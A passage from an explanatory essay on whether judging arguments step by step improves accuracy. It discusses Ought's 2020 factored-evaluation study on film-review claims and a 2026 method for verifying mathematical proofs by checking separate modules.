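The comparison assumes that the judge gets the full multiplication right about 94% of the time and each small check right about 99% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliably people do either task. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets too. Many small checks generally do better only if each is so much easier that the judge almost never gets it wrong, because the judge spends less effort on each check and a true claim has more chances to fail.

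### Steps that are small but hard to judge

A short step can still be hard to judge. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations, and a second expert could add quotations as rebuttals. Some judges saw the main claim with its sub-claims, while others saw a single sub-claim with its quotations. A claim passed only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid.

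The researchers analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than guessing. Breaking the argument into steps helped, and with the most favourable settings for combining the judgments, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, and other settings reduced the share of accepted claims that were true from about 90% to 60%. Different judges also gave widely different ratings to the same step.

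One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. The full review made clear that they were older, partly by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this well. A judge could read the quotations carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the correcting information was elsewhere in the review.

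Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In one argument, the sub-claims established that a reviewer was glad a film was reaching audiences despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad its *political message* was spreading, but the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals could contain only quotations and there was no sentence to quote. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted, and missing evidence contributed to eight of those errors.

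Mathematical proofs may be easier to divide, because each part can state everything it relies on. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results it uses are correct. In one proof, a lemma established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but a later module took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The error is easy to see when the lemma is written out next to the module, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but not the stronger claim.

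In a test on 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged, checking each paper's modules separately found substantially more of the errors than having a model judge the paper as a whole. On competition proofs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but checking modules separately raised fewer false alarms.

Rewriting the proof can itself go wrong, since the model may unknowingly fix a mistake or introduce a new one. Barkallah and colleagues can have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences, but that comparison is another judgment about a long text, with no witness to confirm that the two versions match.
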